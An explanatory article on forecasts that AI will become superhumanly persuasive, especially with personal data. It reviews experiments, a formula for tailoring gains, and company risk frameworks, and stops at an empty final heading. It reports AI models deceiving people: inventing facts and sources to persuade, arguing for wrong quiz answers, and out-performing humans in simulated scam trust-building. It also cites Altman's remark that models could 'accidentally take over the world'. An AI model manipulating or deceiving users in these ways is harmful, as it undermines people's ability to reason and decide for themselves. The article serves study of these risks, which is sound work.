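# Forecasts of superhuman AI persuasion based on detailed knowledge of individuals

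## What is forecast, by whom, and how would one tell?

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on X that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people at general intelligence, and added that this might have "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces the post. Researchers and technology leaders have made similar predictions both before and since. They expect AI systems to become better than humans at changing what people believe, prefer or do.

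A stronger version of the forecast, which Altman's post does not make, adds personal data. On this view, an AI that knows a great deal about a person can find words that persuade that person, and a more capable AI can use the same knowledge more effectively.

Altman expected AI to surpass people at persuasion clearly earlier than at general intelligence, meaning roughly the whole range of mental work. His forecast would be wrong if AI surpassed people at general intelligence first, or if the two happened so close together that the gap made no practical difference.

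Altman did not say in his post which humans the AI would surpass, on what sort of belief, after how long a conversation, or how long the change would have to last. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, noted a week later that he had not explained the "strange outcomes" either. In Lee's interviews for Fox News, Phil Siegel, the founder of a non-profit that simulates disasters, thought that some AI technology was "already at that point". Aiden Buzzetti, who runs a political group called the Bull Moose Project, saw "nothing superhuman about it" and compared a persuasive AI to a rhetorically gifted human. Both were judging the same generation of chatbots, and nobody could show either of them wrong without an agreed test.

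### Persuasion, manipulation, personalisation and targeting

Researchers in this field usually define persuasion broadly, as changing what a person believes, prefers or does through communication. The definition deliberately leaves out intent. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) count any change an AI system causes in its users' beliefs as AI persuasion, whether or not anyone intended it. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that the model was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him of that.

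Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. A doctor who shows a patient the figures on blood pressure and strokes is persuading, while a salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating. Many cases fall in between, such as a chatbot that misleads by carefully selecting true facts.

Deception raises the problem of intent again, because people usually call a statement deceptive only if the speaker meant to mislead. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes an approach that counts any output as deceptive if it is false or leads to false beliefs, whatever the system "believes". This avoids an argument about machine minds, but according to the review, researchers may also lose useful analytical tools.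 A test of the forecast that records only how far opinions moved cannot show whether good reasons or tricks moved them, so a large effect is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

Personalisation, also called tailoring, changes a message to fit what the persuader knows about its recipient. Targeting uses knowledge about an audience to choose who receives a message, or which of several ready-made messages each person receives, without changing the content. A campaign for a new railway is targeting if it posts its leaflet only to commuters. It is personalising if it rewrites the leaflet for one commuter who has complained online about the price of petrol. The persuader may already have the necessary facts, in a voter file or a purchase history, or may have to deduce them. Deducing facts that a person did not state, such as age, income or personality, from what the person wrote is called attribute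 inference.

### What would count as superhuman

People use the word "superhuman" for at least three different achievements, and each needs its own test.

The lowest bar for superhuman persuasion is persuading better than ordinary people do. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning listeners to either an AI or a volunteer with no special skill, having both argue for the same positions, and comparing how far the listeners' opinions move.

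A higher bar is to persuade better than the best human persuaders. The design stays the same, but the human side now consists of people who persuade for a living or win prizes for it, with time to prepare and a reason to try hard. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a June 2026 test of this kind, in which leading AI models beat champion debaters and professional political canvassers in text conversations. Such a test can only compare AI with the best persuaders the researchers managed to recruit. Burtell and Woodside also point out that body language and speech patterns play a large part in whom people decide to trust, so a contest in typed text prevents human persuaders from using some of their skills.

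The most demanding standard for superhuman persuasion is changing minds that no human could change. An AI could beat the average of human experts without meeting this standard, since the experts may have moved the same listeners by a smaller amount. A suitable test would start with people whom skilled persuaders had already tried and failed to persuade. Researchers would randomly assign half to new human experts and half to the AI, then look for changes of mind that only the AI brought about.

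Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, proposed a test that comes near this level. People are told that they are about to talk to an AI that can generate fake videos and may be lying to them, and they can then talk to it for as long as they like. Barnes would call the AI "highly competent" at persuasion if about half of them then trusted it above other sources of information for the next few days. The warning makes the test demanding because it puts people on their guard.

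An AI that was no more persuasive than an ordinary person in any single conversation could still shift more opinion in total, because it can hold millions of conversations at once. Barnes thought that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than existing mass persuasion does, and that a shortage of personal time limits that influence. AI companions and assistants could remove that shortage without being superhuman in any of the three senses.

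### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the relevant experiments share a basic design. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the country should build more nuclear power stations. They then randomly assign people to two groups of 1,000. One group spends ten minutes talking to an AI that argues for building more. The other, the control group, talks to the same AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

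| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues for nuclear power | 50 | 59 |
| Control | 50 | 51 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups at the end, 59 − 51 = 8 percentage points. The group in the first row rose by 9 points, but the control group rose by 1 point without any persuasion, because people's answers drift when they are asked the same thing twice. The researchers can attribute the other 8 points to the conversation because they assigned people to groups at random. If people had picked their own group, those who chose to discuss nuclear power might have been more willing to change their minds from the start.

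The same design can compare the AI with a human persuader. If another 1,000 people talk to a human persuader and finish at 56, the human effect is 5 points and the AI's advantage is 3. To find out what personal data contributes, researchers can run two AI groups that differ only in whether the model receives a profile of the listener. The difference between the two groups' results is the gain from personalisation, which can be close to zero even when the AI is very persuasive.

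Small differences are hard to detect. If the standard deviation of ratings (a measure of how widely individuals differ) is 25 points, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 1,000 is 25 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 2.2 points either side of the estimate. If ratings from before the conversation have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ratings, adjusting for them multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which narrows the interval to about 1.3 points either side. Such an experiment would clearly detect an effect of 8 points but might well miss a gain of 1 point from personal data.

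An effect of 8 points is an average, which could arise if everybody moved by 8 points or if one person in five moved by 40 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. A forecaster worried about individuals would most like to know the individual treatment effect, which is how much a given message would change a given person, compared with that person not receiving it. No experiment can observe this directly, since nobody can both have and not have the same conversation. A rating a few minutes later is also not a measure of lasting belief. Barnes warned that what people say they believe straight after a conversation may differ from what they actually believe, and that evidence of lasting change in their actions is harder to collect.

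Researchers can vary the AI as well as the audience. They can change the model's scale, which is the amount of computation used in its initial training, when it learns to predict text. They can also change its post-training, the later training that shapes how it behaves, which can include training aimed at persuasion. They can add a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies, here by how much each is likely to change the listener's attitude, so that the system can send the highest-scoring one. Researchers also look for features of the conversation that might explain the effect, such as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made, true or false.

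These distinctions matter for the forecast because "more capable AI" could mean any of them. If larger models are more persuasive even when their developers don't intend it, superhuman persuasion may be a by-product of general progress, but if the gains come mainly from post-training, somebody has to decide to pursue them.

### Earlier and later forecasts

Others made similar predictions before Altman, and their forecasts differ in how much they rely on personal data. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined several kinds of software. Some would analyse audiences for campaigns. Some would choose what people read, like existing recommender systems, which select what each user sees, usually to maximise predicted engagement such as clicks and viewing time. There would also be chatbots, and "coaches" that study a target's past conversations and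 advise a human persuader on what to say next.

Kokotajlo gave two main reasons why such tools might become powerful before artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most mental work). The first was that weak versions already existed and could improve step by step without any breakthrough in general reasoning. The second was that software with access to millions of conversations could refine intricate strategies of persuasion that work only after much practice on similar targets, which a human persuader never has the records or time to do. The forecast therefore rests largely on data about many people who resemble the target, with a detailed file on the target as an extra. Kokotajlo also expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve alongside it, and labelled the whole essay speculation.

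A year later, Barnes's essay put more weight on how well persuasion suits machine learning. A conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a system can learn to persuade without learning to plan over months. Feedback is also cheap. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. This is an argument for the order of events Altman later predicted, because persuasion needs only short-range planning, while running a company or a research programme needs much more.

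Barnes weighed this against the record of persuasion attempts so far. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Human evolution probably also favoured people who were hard to manipulate, so there are unlikely to be easy tricks left for an AI to find.

Barnes then estimated the probability that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. Barnes gave 15% to the "highly competent" persuader described above. Barnes gave 30% to an AI companion with as much influence on its user's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and also 30% to an AI assistant whose advice the user would rather take than a friend's. Barnes called these "very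 made-up numbers", but they are estimates for nearly the same claim as Altman's post, and all three are well below 50%.

Personal data is secondary in Barnes's argument. The companion and the assistant are both tailored to one individual, and Barnes expected that knowing how a person's beliefs depend on one another would allow more precise persuasion. But persuasion in these scenarios depends mostly on trust built up over time. Someone who talks to an assistant every day and finds it reliable on matters they can check will tend to believe its other claims too.

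Burtell and Woodside's paper came out in 2023, some months before Altman's post. Their list of ways in which AI might out-persuade a dedicated human hardly mentions personal data:

- It can draft many replies and send whichever is likely to persuade most, like a politician with a team of speechwriters.
- It has no reputation to protect and never tires of difficult company.
- It can keep talking for as long as the other person likes, at low cost, and check in as often as is useful.
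- It can adjust its approach on the basis of everybody else it has talked to.
- It can take on a role, such as that of a mental health professional, and gain confidence that it has not earned.

The same authors also named weaknesses of AIs as persuaders. An AI has no body or first-hand experience, people may distrust it, and it is unclear whether people conform to a machine in private as they do to those around them.

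Elsewhere, the paper states that persuasion works best when it is personal and that better AI could make access to personal data more valuable. The evidence for the first claim is thin. It comes from marketing figures, in which 76% of customers say that a lack of personalised recommendations frustrates them and 78% say they are more likely to buy again from companies that personalise. These figures describe what shoppers say they like and do not show that a tailored argument changes more minds than a good general one.

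Altman returned to the subject with a different worry in October 2025, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He said AI models might "accidentally take over the world", and he found this scarier than a bad person using AI or an AI that deliberately seizes power, which he said were the more common fears among people who think about AI safety. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince everybody of something without any person or AI intending it.

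This scenario needs reach and repetition, but not a file on each user or superhuman skill. Altman came closer to the idea of a message fitted to the individual when he repeated a warning he had once heard, that people who feel immune to propaganda have not yet met the right piece of it. He also said he hopes to build an assistant that connects to all of a person's services and "gets to know you over your life", but he did not link that plan to the danger. Cowen was not convinced of the danger and replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

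The best-known recent statement is from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. On 19 October 2026 he wrote on X that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to kill it with a single blow. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) pointed out that Musk neither defined the word nor gave an example. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that he offered no evidence.

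Taken at face value, Musk's post is about the highest bar, since no human persuader can reliably overturn a stranger's views immediately. He attributes the persuasive power to intelligence and does not mention personal data. The post also differs from Altman's 2023 claim about the order in which AI would surpass human abilities. Musk was writing about superintelligences, so he could be right even if persuasion were the last human skill that AI surpassed.

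### The opposite order

Some people expect AI to become superhuman at persuasion relatively late. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post on how an AI might gain political power, guessed that this would happen long after AI became superhuman at mathematics, programming and other fields with checkable answers. The commenter argued that persuading others has long helped people survive and reproduce, so evolution has probably honed the human mind for persuasion but not for mathematics, which makes people harder to beat at persuasion. The commenter added that feedback on persuasion takes a long time to arrive, which slows training, but had some doubt about the forecast because language models were already fairly persuasive.

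This forecast has done well on mathematics. In 2026 AI solved some of the field's most famous open problems, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI that November. The commenter's forecast is compatible with Altman's, because Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence and the commenter compared it with mathematics. Both are right if AI surpasses people at mathematics first, at persuasion next and at everything else later.

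Whether the commenter was also right that the delay would be long depends on what counts as superhuman persuasion. If beating expert persuaders in a text conversation is enough, the June 2026 experiment suggests that the delay was not long. Tadepalli doubts that this is enough. He classes real-life persuasion as a "fuzzy" task, meaning that success is hard to score, and thinks the experiments test an easy version of it.

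### Where AI companies rank the risk

The companies that build the most advanced models publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two months after Altman's post. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that persuasion was one of the framework's main risk areas, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

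In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas of risk it tracks. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked area must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it. Persuasion is also absent from a second list of areas that OpenAI is still researching, which includes long-range autonomy and the deliberate hiding of abilities. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

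To get a tracked category, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and many of them need solutions at the level of society. The last criterion looks the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. But a framework built around sudden harms is not designed to catch a slow, unnoticed drift in what everybody believes, which Altman described to Cowen six months after the change as the scarier possibility.

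*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasoning unpersuasive. He also put the question to OpenAI's model o3, and its response was that the reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that the category should be put back.

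Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, its term for a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings over the course of the model's interactions with them, so it covers gradual as well as sudden influence. It is narrower than persuasion in general. Dawn Bloxwich, a Google DeepMind director quoted on the University of Birmingham page, has explained why a company might want the narrower scope, saying that the same ability could help people eat better or drop bad habits.

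OpenAI's framework may change again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had begun to rewrite it. Both events behind that decision concern cybersecurity. One unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update that moved persuasion out of it.

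## Why might detailed knowledge of a person multiply an AI's persuasive power?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in January 2026 about future AI systems that follow people's daily lives and influence them over months or years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that an AI agent that got to know someone over years, and used that knowledge to shape all of the person's opinions, would be "dramatically more powerful" than propaganda on TikTok. He thought such systems would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people".

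Other writers have described the steps by which knowledge of a person could become influence over that person. Put together, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People differ in what moves them, so a message that works well on one person may do little to another.
2. Software can learn these differences from data about each person.
3. A capable model can find or write a message that fits the person.
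4. The model can see how the person responds, correct its guesses and try again, over many conversations.
5. Personal data is therefore worth more to a more capable model, and extra capability is worth more to a model that has the data.

The premises support this conclusion only if a more capable model can extract more from a person's file than a crude program can. If a crude program could already extract everything useful, data and capability would each help, but neither would make the other more valuable.

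### The friend and the confidence trickster

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fact that some people already know others in this kind of detail. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes took what the most charismatic humans could achieve, given plenty of time and data on their target, as a lower bound on what is possible. Barnes expected that bound to be quite high, and suggested estimating it from how much people's views change under the influence of a husband or wife.

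Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has told an employer's chatbot about poor sleep, burnout and money trouble after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate. If the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them, it has enough information to argue for either answer, by emphasizing the unpaid bills or the exhaustion. A stranger would have to guess which mattered more to the nurse, while a close friend would know and would normally want what was best for the nurse.

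Confidence tricksters get to know people in order to exploit them. In "pig butchering" scams, criminals spend weeks or months building a romance by text message before they mention a fake investment. According to WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), researchers from universities in India, Italy, Australia and Israel simulated the trust-building stage with chatbots and with human operators, and the chatbots did better. The finding only partly supports the idea that detailed knowledge makes an AI more persuasive, because the chatbots may have won trust by being patient and attentive with everybody rather than by learning each target's weak points.

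### From personal facts to a fitted message

Nearly everyone has some of the same weak points, including mental shortcuts such as anchoring, which is judging a price against the first figure one hears. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that each person also has particular fears, hopes, debts and illnesses, and that anyone who knows about them can use them to steer that person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) discusses stable personality traits, such as neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), as another vulnerability that AI could exploit.

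Companies hold a great deal of this information. Susser and colleagues note that commercial profiles often contain thousands of data points about one individual. They also report that in 2017 an Australian newspaper exposed internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target them with advertisements.

Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, quotes a study of the "memories" that ChatGPT stores about its users. The chatbot had created 96% of them without the user asking. About 28% contained personal data as European privacy law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. These are percentages of memories, so they don't show how complete or accurate ChatGPT's picture of any one user is.

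The third step is to turn such a picture into a message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) describes a possible "manipulation machine", in which one program infers people's personalities from the text they read and another writes each person a suitable political advertisement, with no human involved. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* uses research on nutrition advice to explain why fitted messages might work better. Advice that matches someone's habits, needs and beliefs feels relevant, so the person pays more attention to it and remembers it better.

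The board game Diplomacy shows what a model can do with predictions about particular people. Players negotiate in private before moving their armies, so they must persuade one another. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, an AI system from Meta that predicted the other players' intentions and wrote its messages accordingly. In 2022 it came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who did not know it was an AI. An earlier system, trained entirely by playing against itself, learned a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. It beat humans in the two-player game but did extremely badly alongside programs trained on human play. Its skill was worth little there without data about how people behave. The argument requires skill to depend on data in this way, but the missing data concerned people in general, not individual opponents.

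For the fourth premise, Susser and colleagues contrast a roadside billboard, which people see only when they drive past, with websites and apps, which adapt to each user and keep learning about them during use. A chatbot can also ask users about their views. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks a user what they thought of a political debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. The user's answer would show the chatbot which doubts to raise.

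TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as saying that studies had found AI about as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better than a person if both could see the target's Facebook page. If so, the page helped the AI more than the human persuader. But Hinton was recalling other people's studies, and comparing an AI with a human doesn't show whether a stronger model would get more from the page than a weaker one.

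### A model of the argument

A simple model makes the argument precise. It is an illustration, and real audiences will not follow it exactly.

Suppose a message's effect on a person is the sum of a general effect, b, which is the same for everybody, and a personal deviation. The deviation is positive if the message suits the person unusually well and negative if it suits them badly. The deviations average zero and have a standard deviation of s percentage points, so s measures how much it matters which message a person gets.

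The persuader has K different messages and sends the one that it predicts will suit the person best. Its predictions have a correlation of r with the true deviations. A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are useless, and 1 means that they are perfect. If the deviations are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the predictions do too, the expected gain from tailoring is:

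gain = r × s × m(K)

Here m(K) is the expected maximum of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The formula takes three steps to derive:

- Rescale the predictions so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the K predictions will then be m(K) on average.
- A message with a rescaled prediction of z has an expected true deviation of r × s × z. The factor r is there because the highest predictions are partly lucky errors, and the worse the predictor, the larger the share of luck.
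- Put m(K) in place of z.

The persuader's total expected effect is b plus this gain. The table gives the gain for a weak case, three cases that each improve one quantity, and a case that improves all three.

| Case | s (points) | r | K | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tailoring | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.46 |
| More messages | 1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| Better predictions | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.4 |
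| People who differ more | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.4 |
| All three | 3 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 8.8 |

Tripling r or s triples the gain, while a hundredfold increase in K only about doubles it. Going from 1,000 messages to a million raises m(K) only from 3.24 to about 4.9. The last case is 19 times the first because the improvements multiply (3 × 3 × 2.1 ≈ 19). An AI that can write endless drafts therefore gains little from doing so unless readers really differ and it can tell which draft suits each one.

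Even these figures overstate the gain from writing many drafts, because a model's drafts tend to resemble one another. If the deviations of any two drafts for the same person have a correlation of 0.75, the gain falls by half, because only the differences between drafts help in choosing the best one. Some people may also be easier to persuade with any message. Knowing who they are helps in deciding whom to target, but not what to write to them.

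### Adding and multiplying

"More capable" can mean several things, and only some of them support the conclusion. Suppose that a weaker model has a general effect, b, of 5 points, and that a file on the listener adds 0.46 points, as in the weak case. A stronger model might argue better with everyone, raising b to 10 points and the total with the file to 10.46. The file still adds 0.46 points, so the effects of capability and data add rather than multiply.

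Suppose instead that the stronger model is no better with strangers but reads people more accurately, so that r rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The same file is now worth 0.92 points, twice as much as before. Capability and data compound in this way only if capability raises r, s or K.

The case for compounding is strongest for r, because accurate predictions require both a capable model and information about the listener. A capable model that knows nothing about a listener can't predict how that person differs from others, and neither can a weak model with detailed information. Compounding through r must eventually stop because a correlation cannot exceed 1. A persuader that starts at r = 0.3 can therefore increase its gain by a factor of at most 3.3 by improving r. Any further increase must come from K, which brings slow returns, or from s.

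Greater capability could raise s if it made every message proportionally stronger. For example, if deviations are always a fifth of the general effect b, raising b from 5 to 10 points also raises s from 1 to 2, which doubles the value of the file. Whether the file adds to persuasive power or multiplies it therefore depends partly on whether differences between people stay the same size or grow with the average effect.

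An AI can also write many drafts without any personal data and choose the one that works best on most people. Real drafts differ in overall quality, so this raises b. A fair test of tailoring therefore has to compare the tailored message with the best general one rather than an average draft.

"Personalisation" covers techniques that belong in different parts of the formula. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish three: signalling that a message was made for its recipient, giving people information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever drives their behaviour. The formula describes content matching. A signal such as the recipient's name might catch almost anyone's attention, in which case it raises b. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that these differences may explain why findings on personalisation conflict. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI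 Mastering the Art of Persuasion* adds that studies also differ in whether they tailor to demographics, personality or morals.

To test for compounding, researchers would need to compare how much personal data adds to the effect of a weaker and a stronger model. This would take four groups, with each model tested with and without the data. The experiment would have to be large. With 1,000 people per group, a standard deviation of 25 points and the adjustment for earlier ratings described in the first section, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains extends about 1.9 points either side. That is too wide to reliably detect an increase in the gain from 0.46 to 0.92 points. Narrowing the interval to 0.46 points either side would take about 16,000 people per group.

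### Objections in principle

The same reasons may persuade nearly everyone, in which case s is small and even perfect predictions add little persuasive power. If s is 1 point, r is 1 and K is 1,000, the gain is only 3.2 points. To estimate s, researchers could randomly assign many different messages on several topics to many people, and check whether the same kinds of message consistently work best on the same kinds of people. A difference between two messages' average effects shows only that one works better overall, so it can't be used to estimate s.

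The size of s also depends on what counts as a message. A contributor to *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion*, a discussion on LessWrong, concluded that blackmail and bribery work best, and that an AI could find out everyone's secrets, fears and desires and what would make them give in. Blackmail depends heavily on personal data, because a threat to reveal a secret works only on the person whose secret it is. But Susser and colleagues would class blackmail as closer to coercion, which limits people's options, than to persuasion, which gives them reasons. Blackmail can change what a person does without changing their beliefs, and experiments on opinions do not measure it.

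A second objection is that r may be limited because part of how someone responds may depend on a bad night's sleep or a chance remark that no file records. If such things account for half of the variance in the deviations, r cannot exceed the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, however capable the model is. A file full of someone's opinions also contains many examples of what they think but few of what changes their mind, which is what the model has to predict. Researchers can measure r by predicting in advance which message will work best on each person, assigning the messages at random, and comparing the predictions with the results.

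The average gain from tailoring is not enough to tell whether s or r is small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a gain of 0.43 points, close to the weak case in the table. With 10 messages, the weak case has an s of 1 and an r of 0.3, which gives 0.46 points, but an s of 3 and an r of 0.1 would give the same result. Perfect predictions would raise the gain to 1.5 points if s is 1, and to 4.6 if s is 3. Someone who expects better models to make personal data much more useful is in effect assuming that s is large and r has so far been low.

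Some people may have no message that would persuade them, at least on some questions. The model leaves this out because it draws messages from a normal distribution, and enough draws will always eventually produce a good one. But a real argument needs content, and there may be nothing true or plausible that would make a committed vegetarian want to eat veal. Barnes's point that evolution probably favoured people who were hard to manipulate also supports this possibility. The test for the highest standard of superhuman persuasion, on people whom skilled persuaders have failed to move, would also show whether better-fitted messages can persuade them.

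The formula could also greatly underestimate the value of a wider search, because it assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme deviations are very rare. Even with s at 3, fewer than one message in 70 billion would beat the general effect by 20 points. Altman has remarked that people who feel immune to propaganda have not yet met the right piece of it. This implies a different distribution, in which each person has a few messages that work far better than all the rest. If that is right, researchers should see rare but very large changes of mind, and the same messages should produce them again in new people with the same characteristics.

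Using knowledge of a person can even lower b if the person notices. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and argue that once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, they factor that into their decision. The nurse might discount advice that relied too obviously on the divorce. Researchers could test for this effect by giving two groups the same tailored message and telling only one group that the sender had used their personal data.

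The remaining quantities are easier to observe. Researchers can measure b by testing an untailored message against a control group. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how an AI's overall effect compares with that of skilled people, though an AI could outperform them through b alone. To test K, researchers can let the same predictor choose from 10 drafts for some people and from 1,000 for others, and see whether the extra choice persuades people more.

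The formula covers a single message, but Amodei's warning is about years of contact. If every conversation added 0.46 points and none of the change wore off, 20 conversations would add about 9 points, roughly as much as the most favourable case in the table. A small gain from tailoring could therefore matter a lot in a long relationship, but only if the changes last and later conversations keep adding to them.

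## Is AI already more persuasive than skilled people?

*Measuring model persuasiveness*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, found that the company's best model, Claude 3 Opus, was about as persuasive as ordinary people writing short arguments. The study used 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read a 250-word argument for it and rated it again. Human writers changed the ratings slightly more than Claude 3 Opus did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper acknowledges that the writers were not experts in persuasion, though they were competing for a bonus. The model's score is an average over four sets of instructions, so it understates what the model achieved with the best set. Across the models tested, the most persuasive instructions allowed the model to make up facts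 and sources.

OpenAI instead had its models reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters graded these replies, along with persuasive replies by people on the forum, from 1 to 5. A model's percentile was the probability that a random reply from it would get a higher grade than a random human one. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), GPT-4o and the newer o1 both scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (January 2025) reported a score in the same range for a third model. The company reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile.

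A 95% chance of beating a human reply requires a large lead. If human and AI grades are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the AI's average grade must be 1.645 × √2 ≈ 2.3 standard deviations above the human average. The models' scores correspond to a lead of 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. But the raters only judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody checked whether it changed the original poster's mind. A model can also beat most human replies and still lose to the best ones. OpenAI concluded that neither o1 nor o3-mini outperformed top human writers.

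*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations, which would be half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 writing a single message of under 200 words. The average is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive newer models are in conversation.

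### Persuaders with money at stake

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), gave human persuaders a financial incentive. People took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and they earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a partner who argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders were paid when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

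When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the change in accuracy from the 70.2% that people scored alone is a better measure of influence. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when arguing for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

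Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became less likely to follow Claude afterwards, but this did not happen with human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

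Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with professional political material in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to chat with one of four models, watch a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, or watch an unrelated video. The topic was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Compared with the unrelated video, the advertisement increased the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 0 to 100 scale.

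On a second topic, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers substituted an estimate from their earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples. The estimate was 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups did not come from the same randomised experiment.

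In both comparisons, the chatbots' format gave them an advantage apart from skill. They wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections, while a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150 spoken words and can't answer any. The experiment shows that a conversation with a chatbot can be more persuasive than an advertisement, but the same conversation with a skilled person might have been too.

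### The contest with experts

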